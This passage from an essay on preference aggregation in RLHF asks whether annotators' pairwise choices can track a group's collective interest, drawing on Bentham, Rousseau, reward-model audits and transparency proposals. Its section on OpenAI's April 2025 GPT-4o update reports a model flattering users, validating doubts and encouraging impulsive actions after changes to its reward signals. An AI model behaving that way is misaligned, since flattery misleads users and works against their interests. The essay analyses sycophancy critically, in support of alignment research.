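For some purposes, individual choices are enough to work out what is good for a group. A caterer who asks 100 guests what they want for lunch can serve all of them well, even if the guests never discuss their reasons. Critics of aggregation think many questions about a model's behaviour are different, because what is good for a group can depend on things that no member's choice reflects. Whether they are right depends partly on what a collective interest is, which philosophers dispute.

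### Four accounts of a collective interest

The simplest account treats a collective interest as the sum of individual interests. Bentham gives this account in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he calls the community a "fictitious body". For Bentham, something is in a person's interest if it adds to their pleasures or reduces their pains. The sum therefore depends on how things affect people, not on what they choose. An option that made everyone miserable would count against the collective interest even if everyone chose it.

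On a second account, the collective interest includes only the interests that members share. *The Common Good*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists roads, courts, clean air and civil liberties as typical examples of what serves these interests. Citizens owe it to one another to maintain these things because they are fellow citizens, much as parents owe their own children food and clothing. Bentham's sum counts everyone's pleasure alike, regardless of any such relationship.

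Philip Pettit argues in *The common good* (2004) that "common interests" has to mean the interests people share as members of the public. If a common interest had to leave everybody better off on balance, hardly any law would serve one. For example, a law against factory smoke may cost a factory owner more in profits than she gains from cleaner air. The law is then against her interest on balance, but she still has an interest in clean air as a member of the public.

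Theorists also disagree about how to treat interests that only some people have. On a communal view, citizens should often set these aside and ask only what serves them all as citizens. On a distributive view, they should weigh the interests of different groups by a fair principle, such as John Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. The distributive view is easier to implement computationally, because a developer who knew each group's interests could apply the principle to them. MaxMin-RLHF attempts roughly this.

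On a third account, the collective interest is whatever a fair procedure would decide. For pluralists such as Robert Dahl, that procedure can be bargaining among groups that pursue their own ends, as long as every important group has some influence. Joshua Cohen expects citizens to do more than bargain. They have to give one another reasons that equals could accept, and "this is good for me" doesn't count as one.

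Revel and Pénigaud (2025) take a related view in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They think the collective will does not exist independently of the procedures people use to find it. Polls, elections and AI summaries can offer "reasonable representations" of it, which respond to real changes in opinion but can also mislead. They would use AI summaries to guide public discussion but never to make binding decisions. If they are right, a reward model cannot discover an already existing collective will. But a defender of aggregation can reply that a fair vote is also a procedure.

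The fourth account comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), which contrasts the will of all, the sum of what people want for themselves, with the general will, which considers only the common interest. Rousseau thought that separate votes could reveal the general will, so the contrast is not in itself an objection to reward models. The general will is "found by counting votes", he writes, as long as voters say whether a law serves the common interest and not whether it suits them. His example of a voter who answers the wrong question is a man who sells his vote.

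Rousseau preferred that well-informed citizens not communicate before they voted, because he feared that factions would leave fewer independent opinions to count. Annotators who follow one company's written instructions may create the same problem, since thousands of labels can reflect a single view of what the standard should be.

Condorcet's jury theorem is one explanation of why such a count might work, though Estlund, Waldron and colleagues debated how well it fits Rousseau. Rousseau adds the condition that the majority must still care about the common interest. Hatch, in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, finds it difficult to see how any voting procedure could guarantee the common good.

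### The argument from missing information

Critics can apply the same argument to all four accounts:

1. A reward model depends on its labels.
2. Each label compares two answers from one annotator's position.
3. Collective interests depend on effects across people and over time, on people nobody asked, and on reasons.
4. So no function of the labels reliably tracks collective interests.

As with strength of preference, the labels may not contain enough information to compute a collective interest. If two situations produce the same labels but differ in what is good for the group, no function of the labels can be right in both.

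Such situations are easy to construct. Suppose 100 colleagues in an office ask a chatbot to comment on their draft reports. The chatbot can comment honestly or flatter the writer. Flattery is worth 1 to the writer, but it leaves mistakes in the report. The time wasted on those mistakes is a loss of 0.02 to each of the 100 colleagues, including the writer.

A writer who compares the two comments gains 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 from flattery and picks it. So does everyone else. But if the chatbot flatters all 100 writers, each of them gains 1 and loses 100 × 0.02 = 2, and so ends up 1 worse off than with honest comments. More generally, if $k$ people receive flattery, the effect on each person is

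$$u(k) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.02k & \text{for those who receive it} \\ -0.02k & \text{for everyone else} \end{cases}$$

Each person is 0.98 better off with flattery, whatever the chatbot does for the others. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Every label favours flattery, so any rule that respects unanimity must choose it, including the Borda rule, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries. Yet all 100 people would rather have a chatbot that flatters nobody than one that flatters everybody. This unanimous preference about the chatbot's overall behaviour conflicts with their unanimous preference about single comments, which is all the labels record.

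In a second office, bad reports waste less time, and each flattering comment makes everyone 0.002 worse off. If people always pick the comment that is better for them, the labels are the same as before, but flattering everyone now leaves each person 0.8 better off overall. A reward model fitted to these labels would score flattery higher in both offices, which is right only in the second.

*Games, Justice and the General Will* (Runciman and Sen, 1965) used the prisoner's dilemma to explain Rousseau's distinction between the will of all and the general will. In the first office, the will of all corresponds to the flattery each writer wants for their own draft, and the general will corresponds to the honest chatbot they would all choose for the whole office.

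Bentham's sum leads to the same conclusion as the general will, since universal flattery lowers the office's total welfare by 100, so the example is no objection to adding up interests. For any one comment, the writer gains 0.98 and the other 99 people lose 0.02 each, for a total of −1, so a correct sum would rule out flattery. The problem is that the labels include only the writer's gain.

### People nobody asked

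In the office, everyone affected at least supplies some labels. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of copyrighted short stories, the developer asks the users but not the writers. Suppose 1,000 users gain 0.01 each and ten writers lose 2 each. Total welfare falls by 10, but every label favours the stories. Including the writers would only change the vote from 1,000–0 to 1,000–10, so a wider panel would not change the result unless the rule also accounts for how much people lose.

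Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer two justifications for giving copyright holders a veto. The first draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that acceptable principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, mutual respect requires people to take seriously writers' claims to own their work. The second is that everyone, including the users, might favour a veto once they properly understood its benefits and drawbacks. Users might realise, for example, that they want writers to be able to keep writing.

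These justifications can lead to different results. If each writer lost only 0.5, total welfare would rise by 5, and Bentham's sum would permit the stories. A writer could still object that the users' enjoyment does not entitle them to her work. Better data about gains and losses would not settle this, because the disagreement is about which account of the collective interest is correct. A veto also has a drawback, because a single writer who would lose almost nothing could block something that thousands of people value.

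Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the rule a developer uses to combine data from the standard that makes an outcome right. Someone who accepts Bentham's standard could still support a veto if it led to greater welfare in practice than counting votes. The critics therefore can't refute Bentham just by showing that a vote went wrong.

### When majority views contradict each other

Labels also omit reasons, and collecting the reasons creates another problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three annotators consider whether a chatbot should add a warning to its advice about fasting. They agree that it should if and only if the advice is risky and a warning would help.

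| | Is the advice risky? | Would a warning help? | Should the chatbot add one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who collects only overall choices would train the model to leave out the warning. A developer who asks about each condition separately, as in a rubric, and then applies the rule the annotators agree on would train the model to include it, even though both developers consulted the same people with the same opinions.

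Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose both conditions hold, and each annotator has an independent 70% chance of being right about each. Voting on the conditions gives the correct decision 61% of the time, and voting on the overall question only 49% of the time. If either condition fails, voting on the overall question does slightly better.

The annotators' votes don't determine which of these methods to pick, even if the developer follows the reasonable advice of a defender of aggregation to pick one and use it consistently. If Ana, Ben and Carla could talk, Ben might persuade Ana that people ignore such warnings, and her change of mind would remove the contradiction. When they label separately, the developer has to decide which of the group's majority views to disregard.

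### Objections to each premise

The first premise leaves out much of what shapes a reward model. The model starts as a language model with a good deal of information about the world, and developers also use signals other than human labels. For example, a written rule against flattery would solve the first office's problem whatever the labels were. Critics can accept this because their argument is about what the labels contribute, and this solution would come from whoever wrote the rule.

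The second premise is false for many labels. Paid annotators usually judge replies to prompts someone else wrote. If the office asked each worker to compare comments on a colleague's draft, flattery would harm that worker by 0.02 and bring no benefit, so the worker would pick the honest comment. If all 100 colleagues voted on each comment, flattery would lose 99 to 1.

People can also consider more than their own interests. Jeremy Waldron, quoted in *The Common Good*, observes that people often vote for what they believe is good for society, on matters such as abortion that may never affect them personally. An annotator can do the same when comparing answers, but her label is then only as reliable as her knowledge of their effects, and a loss of 0.02 to each of 100 people is easy to overlook when reading two comments side by side.

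The third premise holds better for some questions than for others. Whether a user gets a long or a short answer hardly affects anyone else, and the user can tell fairly soon which is more useful. On Bentham's account, the group's interest in such matters is the sum of its members' separate interests, and the labels are at least decent evidence of which answer suits each person. Bentham would not care about people's reasons, except as evidence of an answer's effects.

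Other accounts give reasons a larger role. According to *The Common Good*, most conceptions of the common good hold that citizens should reason in a particular way, so a good outcome is not enough. A judge who rules correctly only to collect her salary falls short of this ideal, as would a society that got good answers from a reward model while nobody cared about anyone else. But this demand applies to citizens, who could meet it while using a reward model as a tool, just as they can while using a voting machine.

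Missing information is also not enough to establish the conclusion. Labels could still track collective interests if the answers people like are usually good for others as well, as a fever is a useful sign of infection even though a thermometer does not detect bacteria. This is often plausible, since a clear and accurate answer helps both the user and anyone who relies on the user's work. The example of the two offices proves that labels of this kind cannot guarantee the right result, but only evidence about real systems can show whether they often lead to the wrong one.

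### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals and chooses how much weight each one gets. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

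The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release check for flattery, and it went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

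In an earlier statement, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The statement is quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's community forum. This fits the critics' third premise, because a user who rates a reply as soon as it appears cannot yet know whether a month of such replies will be good for them.

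The episode is still weak evidence for the whole argument. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The harms it describes also fell largely on the users who received the flattery. This suggests that people's ratings can conflict with their own longer-term interests, whereas in the office example each person gains by making everyone else worse off.

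The main reward signal had apparently been limiting flattery, so the case also does not show that reward signals always encourage it. User feedback even helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days of the release.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery, taking its testers' impressions more seriously, and being willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users like it. That may well serve users better than following their ratings. But it replaces the users' judgement with the company's, so it gives the people affected no more say in what counts as their interest.

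### Asking about policies instead of answers

Aggregators can reasonably reply that the developer in the office example asked the wrong question. Suppose the developer instead asks all 100 colleagues whether the chatbot should flatter everyone or nobody. Each colleague compares a loss of 1 with no loss, so all of them choose honesty. Any rule that respects unanimity then gives the right result without the colleagues having to discuss anything.

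The options have to be general, because the best chatbot for any one writer would flatter only that writer. Rousseau similarly held that laws must come from all and apply to all. Once the colleagues have chosen honesty, the developer still has to turn their choice into scores for particular comments, perhaps by having a language model judge each comment against the winning policy.

Choosing between policies requires more knowledge than choosing between answers. A writer can tell immediately which comment pleases her, but to compare the policies, she has to estimate how the quality of the office's reports would change if 100 colleagues were flattered. If she estimates the harm from each flattering comment at 0.005 instead of 0.02, she will expect to gain 0.5 from universal flattery and vote for it. If most of her colleagues make the same mistake, counting their votes will not correct it.

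Revel and Pénigaud point out that ordinary polls collect people's existing opinions about a fixed list of options, and that somebody has to choose the list and its wording. A poll about policies for a chatbot would have the same weakness. It would also have to include people such as the writers in the copyright example, and it could not include people not yet born. The discursive dilemma would remain, since majorities can support several policies that no model could follow together.

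### Adding up effects on welfare

Another reply is to stop relying on people's choices between answers and add up what the model does to their welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, provides mathematics that could be used for this. It describes each answer by a list of features, such as warmth and detail, and each person $n$ by a list of weights $\theta_n$ for how much they value each feature. For a choice $z$ between two answers, $\alpha_z$ is the difference between their features and $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives the first. The model's impact $\psi$ and person $n$'s welfare $U_n$ are then

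$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\big], \qquad U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

The impact is how much more of each feature the model provides, on average, than it would by picking answers with a coin toss. Multiplying these amounts by a person's weights gives that person's gain or loss compared with the coin toss.

This makes it easy to limit how much anyone loses. The developer looks for the impact that solves

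$$\max_{\psi} \; \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every } n$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of person $n$ in the total and $b_n$ is a floor below which that person's welfare may not fall. The paper proves that the solution is the same as maximising an ordinary weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight.

Suppose a chatbot faces two questions. For one it can give a warm or a blunt answer, and for the other a detailed or a brief one. The table gives each person's gain from the warm answer over the blunt one and from the detailed answer over the brief one, followed by their total welfare compared with a coin toss for each question:

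| | Gain from warm answer | Gain from detailed answer | Welfare with no floor | Welfare with a floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without a floor, the highest total comes from warm and brief answers, and Carla loses on both questions. With a floor of zero, the chatbot gives warm and detailed answers, so Carla's gain on the second question makes up for her loss on the first. The total falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

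The paper applies this method to the choices of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, using 15 features. It calculates that some people would be worse off than with random answers if the developer maximised total welfare, used standard RLHF, or followed the wishes of a person picked at random. Floors prevent these losses, but average welfare falls as they become stricter. Most of this decline comes from protecting a small number of people.

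The paper also proves that, in its model, standard RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that the questions are the same in training and in use, and that the model gives answers with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores.

But the paper infers welfare from people's choices. It estimates each person's weights by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's own choices. Some of these choices are about who should receive a donated kidney or whom a self-driving car should spare. In those cases, a high "welfare" score means that the system acts on a person's moral views, which may not make that person better off.

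In the first office, weights fitted to people's choices about their own drafts would count flattery as a gain for all 100 people, so the floors would not prevent the harm. If people also judged comments on their colleagues' drafts, and the features recorded whose draft each comment was about, the calculation would rule out flattery. Each person would gain 0.98 from the comment on their own draft and lose 0.02 from each of the other 99, for a total of −1. The method can therefore account for effects on other people if the developer collects data on those effects.

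A developer could also measure the effects by experiment, but a standard A/B test would give the wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot flatters a random half of the office. Everyone loses 50 × 0.02 = 1 because of the bad reports, while the 50 people who receive flattery also gain 1. The flattered people end up at 0 and the others at −1, so flattery appears to make people better off. To find its true effect, the developer would have to compare offices where everyone uses the flattering chatbot with offices where everyone uses the honest one. Effects that take years to appear, or that fall on people who never use the product, are even harder to measure.

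### What remains of the critics' argument

The critics are right about one common kind of data, people's choices about the replies they receive themselves. These choices can be the same whether or not the replies harm other people, so no function of them can guarantee a good result for the group. But the critics overstate their case if they mean that individual choices can never reveal a collective interest. Choices about general policies, or about replies to other people, can contain information about such harm if the people choosing understand the effects.

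The remaining problem is more serious on some accounts of collective interest than on others. For Bentham it is largely practical but still difficult, because the developer has to find out how the model affects everyone and compare gains and losses between people. If a collective interest consists of the interests people share as members of the public, someone first has to decide which interests those are. If it is whatever citizens would decide by giving one another reasons, a calculation can inform their discussion but not replace it.

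All of the aggregators' remedies require decisions that cannot be derived from the labels. Someone has to choose whom to ask, which policies to ask them about, which effects to count and how much harm to allow. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that its weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and does not try to say who that should be. It adds that ordinary RLHF already involves such choices, because the developer decides who joins the pool of annotators. People could vote on these matters too, but someone would still have to decide who votes and what the options are.

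## What is opaque about the aggregation step, and why it matters

Outsiders seldom learn how the developer of a commercial model decided whom to ask and how to count the answers. Critics often call this process opaque, but they can mean at least four different problems, and publishing more information would solve only some of them.

### Four kinds of opacity

Developers know who compared the answers, what instructions they followed, and what happened to ties and disagreements, but they don't always disclose it. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper disclosed much of this in 2022, while Anthropic's 2026 system cards disclose very little.

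Even the developer may not know which voting rule is in use. An engineer who keeps only the majority preference for each pair may see this as cleaning the data and not realise that it replaces the Borda rule with Copeland's.

Outsiders may also be unable to inspect the reward model, either because the company keeps it private or because nobody can read its billions of numbers as a statement of values. Lambert and colleagues point out that anyone can prompt a closed chatbot until it misbehaves. Nobody outside the company can search a private reward model for texts that score too high, even though the company may reuse it to train its next system.

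A reward model starts as a language model, so some of its values may come from the text that language model was trained on. A complete record of the labels would not reveal those values.

In their 2023 history of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues distinguish assumptions, which researchers state, from presumptions, which they rely on without stating. Three presumptions concern aggregation: that pairwise choices can serve as a basis for human values, that one model can represent many people's preferences, and that the model's preferences come only from the data collected to train it. Few reward models were public at the time, so these presumptions were hard to test. Researchers have since gathered evidence on all three.

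### Whether pairwise choices can stand for values

A recorded choice does not show which principle the annotator put first. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion."

To measure it, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up a chatbot's principles with public input. GPT-4o judged which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. The answers came from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar public dataset. Principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favoured an answer, or there was what the researchers call a consensus, where at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other.

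They measured how often annotators and models chose against the consensus. They also ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in conflicts, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and compared each model's ranking with the one implied by the human labels:

| | Against the consensus, Anthropic data | Against the consensus, PKU data | Pairs of principles ranked differently from human labels, Anthropic data |
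|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 28.9% | 14.4% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% |

Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling human choices against the consensus arbitrary. The annotators never saw these 21 principles, and a single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favour neither answer. A choice made for a good reason that isn't on the list would count as arbitrary. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers. Its own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected when the same model defines the consensus.

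Cases where principles conflict are more informative. In Anthropic's data, annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often favored being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle prevailed in every conflict. The reward model ordered most pairs of principles as the annotators did, so pairwise choices carry information about people's priorities. But extracting that information required a separate study, which cannot show why an annotator put one principle first in a particular case.

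The researchers also conclude that RLHF may fail to pass annotators' priorities on to the language model. The evidence for this is weak. They showed the model two answers and asked which was better. Llama did worse than chance on Anthropic's data, which suggests that it handled this kind of question badly, but its own answers to users might still have changed in the intended direction.

Written principles do not remove discretion either. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes choices that go against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that the principles annotators enforce can differ considerably from those a developer writes down.

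### Whether one model represents many people

A single set of scores often cannot match even two people's pooled choices. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) also observes that continuous scores put all answers in a strict order, so a reward model can favour one of two equally good answers, and training can then reinforce a meaningless difference. *Diffusion Reward Models* illustrates an alternative by drawing 100 scores for the same answer from each of three models. The model designed to represent several verdicts produced separate clusters of scores, while a conventional one gave the same score every time. This one example cannot show that the clusters match real groups of people.

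Other researchers have tested whose opinions public reward models favour. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM, had seven public reward models score every possible answer, and converted the scores into percentages:

$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

Here $r(q,\omega)$ is the score of answer $\omega$ to question $q$, and the sum covers all the answers offered. Elle compared these percentages with people's answers on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). For PRISM respondents as a whole, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the reward model. The ranking of demographic groups by match varied less between models. In the American surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and the best match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

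But the percentages also depend on how far apart a model's scores are. If a model scores two options equally, the formula predicts a 50–50 split, which is 10 points off for a group that splits 60–40 and 45 points off for one that splits 95–5. Models with closely spaced scores would therefore match divided groups better than united ones, whatever opinions the models favoured. This may explain part of the pattern, since people with more extreme political views were among the groups with the worst match.

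*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The study took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software rules to rewrite them in the dialect. After the rewriting, the models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

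All 17 models also scored the original answers higher than the rewritten ones, but software can produce unnatural sentences, which weakens this as evidence of bias. On 2,365 pairs of texts where people had written both versions, nine models significantly favoured African American Language and six favoured mainstream English. This evidence is also limited because the texts had no prompts, which reward models normally require. The drop in accuracy is more worrying because it suggests that training may serve speakers of the dialect less well.

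Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models on the same pairs of texts and examined five of them closely. Leading models tended to favour sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but also sentences that repeat stereotypes about gender and occupation. These opposite tendencies can average to nearly zero in a single bias score. Across 24 models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (correlation 0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance with so few models.

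Their work also shows how easily an audit can mislead. On one test of everyday moral judgement, a 70-billion-parameter model ranked the acceptable action first in 39.4% of pairs. When the researchers stated in the prompt what they were asking for, it did so in 99.6%. Auditors who don't know how a developer phrases its prompts could report a serious moral failing that never arises in training.

### Whether only the labels shape the model

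The strongest evidence is against the presumption that the labels are the only source of preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has at least 128,000 of them.) One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the model built on Meta's Llama gave its highest to "freedom".

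They also compared the models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between people, things and concepts. Two reward models ranked a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time on average, and a model and the visitors agreed about 65% of the time. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

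The difference in how visitors and models ranked "Black people" is harder to dismiss. Visitors ranked the term at about 200 out of more than 7,000 items, while its average rank across the models was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups often appear in answers that annotators reject as unsafe, so the models learn to penalise the terms themselves. If so, the low scores come from the labels, even if no annotator thought less of these groups.

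In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the underlying language model matters by training pairs of reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They tracked the scores of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama versions ranked achievement words higher and the Gemma versions ranked relationship words higher, as the original language models had.

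With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. After that many, reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

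A likely explanation is that the labels constrain the scores only for answers like those that annotators compared. For other answers, the reward model relies on associations it already had. Inherited values can influence the chatbot through the reward model and also through the policy's own starting model, because the drift penalty keeps the policy close to it. The presumption is therefore false, although enough labels can weaken what the reward model inherits. The experiments used one-word answers and a few value dimensions, so they don't show how much this matters in ordinary conversations.

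Chance in training may matter too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same base model and data, and the variance of their scores for the same answers ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variation could come from a layer scoring every answer higher or lower by the same amount, which would not affect its rankings.

### Claiming to follow the public

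Coyne warns that developers may claim to rely on annotators for their evidence, or for their authority as representatives of the public, while using them largely to extend the designers' own judgement. The developers can then say they had good reason not to interfere, and responsibility for harmful answers seems to pass partly to the annotators. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham.

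Suppose a company announces that a public panel decided how its chatbot discusses abortion, but before the vote, the company's staff removed the panel members whose answers to test questions differed most from the staff's own. If users object to the chatbot's replies, the company can point to the panel, even though its staff made sure the panel would largely agree with the staff.

Coyne presents this as a risk without accusing any company of it. Coyne also sees an advantage in annotators who merely extend the designers' judgement, because the company then clearly remains responsible. On this argument, a company that admits to applying its own standards, as the InstructGPT researchers did, is easier to hold to account than one with a doubtful public mandate.

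A developer can also mislead people without saying anything false. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 paper that claims reward modelling is neutral between ethical views, given enough feedback. They reply that whoever builds a product with the method still has to say which ethics it uses, whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. A company that says only that its model learned "human preferences" has answered none of these questions.

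### From opaque to unrepresentative

An opaque process can still represent people well. A company could recruit a representative sample, combine its judgements fairly and publish nothing about how it did so. Openness does not guarantee representation, since a company could announce that its reward model follows the founder's preferences. The reward models in Elle's audit were public, and they still appeared to match some groups better than others.

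A company's secrecy about its methods may be only weak evidence that it represents its users badly. Companies with something to hide might be more secretive, but companies also keep their methods secret to protect themselves from competitors. Suppose half of all companies represent their users badly, and 90% of those keep their methods secret, compared with 80% of the others. Learning that a company is secretive then raises the probability that it represents its users badly from 50% to only about 53%.

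When the aggregation step is opaque, users lose the ability to contest its result. If a chatbot keeps advising people who care for elderly parents to put their own careers first, users can notice this and complain, but they cannot tell what caused it. Few annotators may have been carers, the developer may have kept only majority verdicts and discarded a large minority's view, or the underlying language model may favour independence over family. Recruiting carers would help in the first case and keeping the full vote shares would help in the second, but in the third the developer may need a different language model or far more data. Without knowing the cause, users cannot argue for a particular change, and the developer can dismiss their complaint as a matter of taste.

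Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles, and they liken the present system to a kangaroo court. Legal precedents develop through individual cases, which leaves time for review and correction, while a pattern in the labels can affect millions of conversations as soon as the company releases a model.

Comparing aggregation with courts may set too high a standard. People accept elections even though voters in a secret ballot give no reasons, because the rules on who may vote and how officials count the votes are public and anyone can challenge a breach. By that standard, developers could keep annotators' names and reasons private as long as they disclosed the procedure. Opacity is more serious if a collective interest is whatever citizens would decide by giving one another reasons, because citizens cannot discuss a procedure that developers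 have not disclosed.

### What disclosure could fix

Better records would reveal many of the undisclosed choices. Lambert and colleagues recommend Reward Reports to help developers refine their goals as they keep training and deploying a system. Gilbert and colleagues proposed these reports in 2022 as a form of documentation for reinforcement learning systems. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to include the reasons for difficult choices, and model documentation to report how annotators used their discretion. Both proposals depend on the developer's honesty, since a company could misrepresent whose judgement it followed.

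Developers could disclose their voting rule with little downside, since this would not reveal any individual labels. But naming the rule is not enough, because the winner under the Borda rule can depend on the pool of answers. A useful disclosure would also cover how the developer selected the answers, treated ties and weighted different groups of annotators.

Public reward models made the audits possible. Christian and colleagues overstated their scarcity in 2025 when they wrote that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had openly released one, since Mire and colleagues had already tested reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The audits did not cover the private reward models behind the leading chatbots, so their results may not apply to those models. Companies that do not want to publish their reward models could give outside auditors confidential access.

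It can be hard to find out how a reward model arrives at a score, even when the model has been released. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, identifies the internal components that contribute most to a score. In a Skywork model that outputs a single score, the top ten components were largely the same for each of four qualities, including helpfulness and safety (an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00). In ArmoRM, which first scores several qualities separately, the overlap was 0.43 to 0.67. If this holds beyond these two models, single-score designs make it harder to trace where a particular value enters.

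Direct preference optimization appears to make inspection harder still, because it trains the policy without a separate reward model. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues counts this as a disadvantage. But an auditor who has both the trained policy and the starting model can still compare answers. In place of a reward score, the auditor uses the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. Mire and colleagues used this log ratio to test several models trained this way alongside ordinary reward models.

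Raw ratios can be misleading for rare words. If training raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a word that goes from 10% to 50%, it is only 1.6, although users would notice this change far more. Christian and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives almost zero for the rare word and 0.48 for the common one.

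The training method thus matters less for outside inspection than what the developer releases. If a company keeps everything private, outsiders can inspect neither a separate reward model nor one implied by the policy. They can calculate the implied scores themselves if the company releases both the starting model and the trained one, but not if it releases only the trained one.

A developer could also design the reward to be readable from the start. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from a rubric whose criteria have adjustable weights. In experiments on political values, harmfulness, sycophancy and discrimination, the researchers changed some of the weights and used the resulting rewards to choose answers for fine-tuning three open models. If a developer published the weights, users could object to a specific one, for example if they thought the weight on avoiding harm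 was too low. Someone would still have to judge how well each answer meets each criterion, and the developer would still decide whether to change the weight.

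## Mediation: settling shared standards among the people affected

Disclosure lets people object to a standard only after a developer has set it. Supporters of mediation want the people affected to work out the standard together. In mediation, people give their reasons, answer one another and can change their minds before anyone sets the standard.

Suppose the five annotators who split three to two over the warm and blunt replies could meet. The one who fears that comforting replies encourage dependence could say so, and another might answer that frightened people don't take in advice until someone has acknowledged their fear. The five might then agree that a reply should briefly acknowledge the stress, give a plan, and suggest a friend who could listen to a rehearsal. Neither original reply does all of this, and counting the original choices could not have produced the rule because nobody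 had offered it as an option. Because the rule is in plain words, people who missed the meeting can read and dispute it.

A new option can even remove the need to weigh one group against another. In the copyright example, users enjoyed chatbot stories that harmed the writers. Suppose the writers explain that they object to copies of their characters but not to new stories in their genre. If original stories give each of the 1,000 users 0.008 instead of 0.01 and don't harm the writers, users still gain 8 in total. Both sides can accept this without agreeing on how to weigh users' pleasure against writers' rights.

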